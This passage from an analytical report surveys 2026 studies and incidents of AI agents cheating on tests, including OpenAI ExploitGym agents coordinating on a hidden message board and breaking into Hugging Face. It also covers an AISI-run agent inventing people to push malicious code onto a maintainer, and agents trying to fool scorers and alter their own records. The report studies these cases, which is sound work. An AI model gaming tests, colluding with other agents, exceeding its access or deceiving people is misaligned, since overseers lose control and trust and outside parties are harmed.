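| Stricter instructions, large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
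| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts, with feedback | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

Giving an agent more options can narrow the gap, as the nourishing syrup did in the earlier menu. When agents that could previously only keep trying were given the option to stop and report an error in the task, two of the models usually took it. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

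Taking options away also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests from the agents cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored their ordinary performance. This restriction worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. It did less to stop agents that knew other methods, so the benefit of blocking one option depended on how many others an agent could find.

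These experiments measure what trained systems do and can't establish what they prefer. A few sentences of instruction cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, which probably wouldn't have happened if it had a strong drive to pass tests. The result fits Carlsmith's hope that an AI will reject forbidden actions when it understands the rule. But GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the contradictory large-project tasks under similarly strict instructions, so its obedience didn't carry over well to more complex work.

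### Whether abler models cheat more

Other tests of coding agents often give the opposite result. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well an agent's programs do on tests the agent can see and on hidden tests. Nearly all models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, but even the strongest models did worse on them. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable.

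The kind of training may matter more than ability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 exploited no loopholes and completed 86% and 88.5% of their tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited loopholes 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, points out that DeepSeek-V3 did so only 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero is a version of V3 with further reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training encouraged the exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* also cautions against inferring a general effect of scale from differences between models, because their training and tasks differ as well.

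*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict its behavior in another. It is therefore hard to attribute cheating to a single drive that grows or shrinks with ability.

An audit of AI agents found that cheating rose sharply and then fell sharply. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge which of 3,810 passing attempts at agent tests had succeeded by deliberate cheating. In SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, agents usually cheated by searching a project's saved history for the real programmers' solution and copying it. The figures show the share of passed tasks on which each model cheated at least once.

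| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise seems to come from more capable agents finding options that earlier ones had missed. Of the tasks that both OpenAI models passed, GPT-5.6 Sol alone cheated on 70, and GPT-5.1 alone cheated on one. But Luo and colleagues used records from tests with different settings, and can't be sure that every model had the same access to the saved history or the internet.

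The same problem makes the fall hard to interpret, because the audit doesn't establish whether better training caused it or the newer models had less access to the solutions. If training was the cause, the fall is good evidence that developers can correct an unwanted tendency within one generation of models, but if access was, it shows only that agents don't take options they don't have. A model that stops cheating may also fail a task and drop out of the figures, but this explains little of the change, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

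Luo and colleagues also tried to repair a few of the tasks and encountered the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. In one task, an agent had used the project's history to read material it wasn't supposed to see. The researchers blocked that route and confirmed that the agent's original commands no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the system, and in seven new attempts, one agent found and read it. After the researchers removed the copy, none of the agents they tested reached the material again, and one passed the task honestly.

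## AI agents that took options their developers did not intend

The coding agents that Luo and colleagues audited cheated on programming tests, but the cheating mostly did no harm beyond producing misleading scores. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more capable agents should find more unforeseen ways to satisfy whatever training taught them to pursue. The attack partly fits that prediction. The agents left long written records of their reasoning, which investigators could search for evidence of what the agents were pursuing.

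### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent shows it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever found the right answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Many of these are probably impossible, because an attacker can't use the flaw to reach the flag, but the agents rarely gave up on them.

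Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

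The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up nearly 50 times as often as a solved one.

On 11 July, one agent gained access to files on Hugging Face's servers and another shared the method on the board. Within hours, the share of agents on the board that had taken part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Their weights and tasks hadn't changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that a new option can change what a system does while its drives stay the same. The evidence is still imperfect, because the agents could also see others joining in, some received direct requests to help, and most had found the board because they were already trying to cheat.

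### What the agents were trying to get

The agents did not need to attack anyone, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they got each flag and reject any obtained the wrong way. They were mostly trying to fool that scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so METR believes the calculated flags would have earned a perfect score.

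The earlier formula for the shortfall assumes that an agent knows which available option it ranks highest. These agents were wrong about which option that was, and their mistake did much more damage than submitting the flags would have. If they had understood the scoring better, they would still have cheated, but they probably would not have attacked another company.

METR used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

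| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure for everyone to use | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
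| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or other agents' records. Both groups were trying to pass the test. OpenAI puts more weight on the second motive and describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July.

METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

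The goal of passing their own test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the others learn something useful. One such agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run. It agreed, reasoning that its "own utility" might already be near zero because it had seen its flag too early.

OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which models share work with copies of themselves through an official tool. Helping other agents in that setting usually helps the user. On the message board, agents with unrelated tasks helped one another cheat. Their cooperation resembles the human taste for sweetness more closely than the cheating does, because a tendency that served the goal of training carried over to a setting where it no longer did. But OpenAI also found that some agents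 had improvised their own channels during training and that training had reinforced this, so the agents may not have been generalising very far.

### What their training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had sometimes rewarded conduct like that seen in July. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to post a message with a particular time on it, but its interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of more of the system than its task allowed, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

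This sort of unauthorised probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs for the model behind the attack. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased sharply.

This supports Pope's view that an AI's bad habits come largely from rewards for bad actions. The agents' drives may have matched their rewards quite well, while the rewards differed from what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's managers didn't foresee what happened in July, but even the message board wasn't entirely new to the agents. Agents had been making similar boards during training since May, and the main model was trained during that period.

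The same history shows how hard Pope's advice is to follow. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to another ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI wiped their messages, blocked the routes they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate, and they soon found another way onto the internet.

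This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. OpenAI blocked particular routes, but the agents still tended to look for such routes, still faced impossible tasks and had plenty of time. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Carlsmith's approach needs an AI to recognise forbidden actions and then reject them. The agents in July were quite good at recognising them. METR found that they often described their actions as outside their task, and found none that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. But their objections rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

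There were exceptions. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. In METR's search of about 1,300 records, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

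In terms of the earlier inequality for going rogue, these agents had some aversion to breaking the rules, but it was too small to outweigh what they hoped to gain. A more accurate concept of "out of scope" would have made little difference.

The strength of that aversion may depend heavily on the surrounding instructions. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is good evidence that a tendency can be strong in one setting and weak in another, but it comes from OpenAI's own test and doesn't establish that the tendency would stay weak if an agent had much more to gain.

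### Whether more capable models do this more often

METR had already found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in June, when it tested the model to measure its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

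The estimate of its ability then depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Every attempt METR recorded on several long tasks involved cheating, so excluding the cheating left no data for those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's record may partly reflect the test conditions.

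Ability alone does not easily explain the July attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model in the attack, an internal research model, as comparable in scale to Sol. METR estimates that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol for about 5%. These shares don't show that the internal model was 19 times as likely to join, because OpenAI has not published how many copies of each model took the test. But OpenAI's findings about persistence and training suggest that differences other than size mattered.

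The clearest comparison that matches what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, Sol's more capable successor, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs and 6.3% of Sol's. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

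OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. OpenAI said that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time" and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

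| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested supply-chain attack (AISI's simulation) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Going beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Cheating on passed programming tasks (Luo and colleagues) | 68% | 0% |

All three rows could be accurate. Training may have taught Astra to avoid the kinds of misconduct that OpenAI had seen and tested for, but not to avoid an elaborate attack in an unfamiliar simulation. This would fit Yudkowsky's warning about fixes made while an AI's options are still narrow. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

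A difference in ability could also explain AISI's result without any change in drives. The Next Web's figures count completed attacks, and a supply-chain attack is difficult. As an invented example, suppose both models tried one in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. Sol would complete an attack in 6% of runs and Astra in almost 30%. Sol's drives would be no better than Astra's, and it would do less harm only because it had fewer options available. The claim about growing option sets predicts this, but the completion rates alone can't distinguish it from Astra being more willing to attack.

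### How often agents stayed within bounds

Most agents in these cases did not take unintended options. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and only about 1,200 of them, or at most about 6%, even used the message board. Many of the rest probably could solve their tasks or had too little time to look for alternatives, so we can't assume they all showed restraint.

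AISI had an incident of its own later that month, during a hacking exercise in which it gave seven models access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, all in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
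| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

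The setting made such behaviour easier. AISI had switched off the developers' filters, hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and in some runs had misconfigured the instructions so that the task seemed impossible to solve within the rules. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so AISI doesn't think the misconfiguration fully explains what happened. AISI is also unsure when the agents realised that their targets were real.

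The other five models misbehaved in none of 44 runs, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If their true rate of misbehavior were 6%, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no cases.

A low rate of misbehavior also gives less protection as people use more agents. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of runs, and better instructions cut that a hundredfold, to 0.2%. Over a thousand independent runs, the chance of at least one case is still about 86%. The runs in July weren't independent, since one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others through the board. Limiting how often a typical agent misbehaves therefore doesn't cap the harm that a large group can do.

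Human safeguards also worked better in some of these cases than in others. A careful maintainer stopped the Mythos 5 agent, and AISI shut down its runs within about an hour of the first alert. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

### Pursuing a score or wanting something stranger

When he published his essay, Carlsmith knew of no AI that had schemed to bring about an alien favourite world, and none of the 2026 incidents is clearly an example. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete the task. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told Fortune that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

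METR also found that at least 20% of the agents whose records it examined showed a clear interest in altering those records, and about 7% managed to do so in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human detection, though it can't rule out that it missed stronger ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that an AI's strangest preferences would be visible this early. Tendencies to pass tests and to help fellow agents could be part of the mixture of shallow drives they expect. But the incidents show only what these tendencies led to with the options the agents had, not what would best satisfy the tendencies.

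An agent with a hidden long-term goal might also want to pass its tests and help copies of itself, so the agents' behaviour alone can't rule out such a goal. They wrote openly and at length about cheating in reasoning that OpenAI could read, which is better evidence against a hidden goal. METR made a similar point about Sol in June, finding its obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring because developers who could catch that would probably also catch something worse.

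That reassurance could disappear as models improve. METR said it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, although this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try to do so. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".
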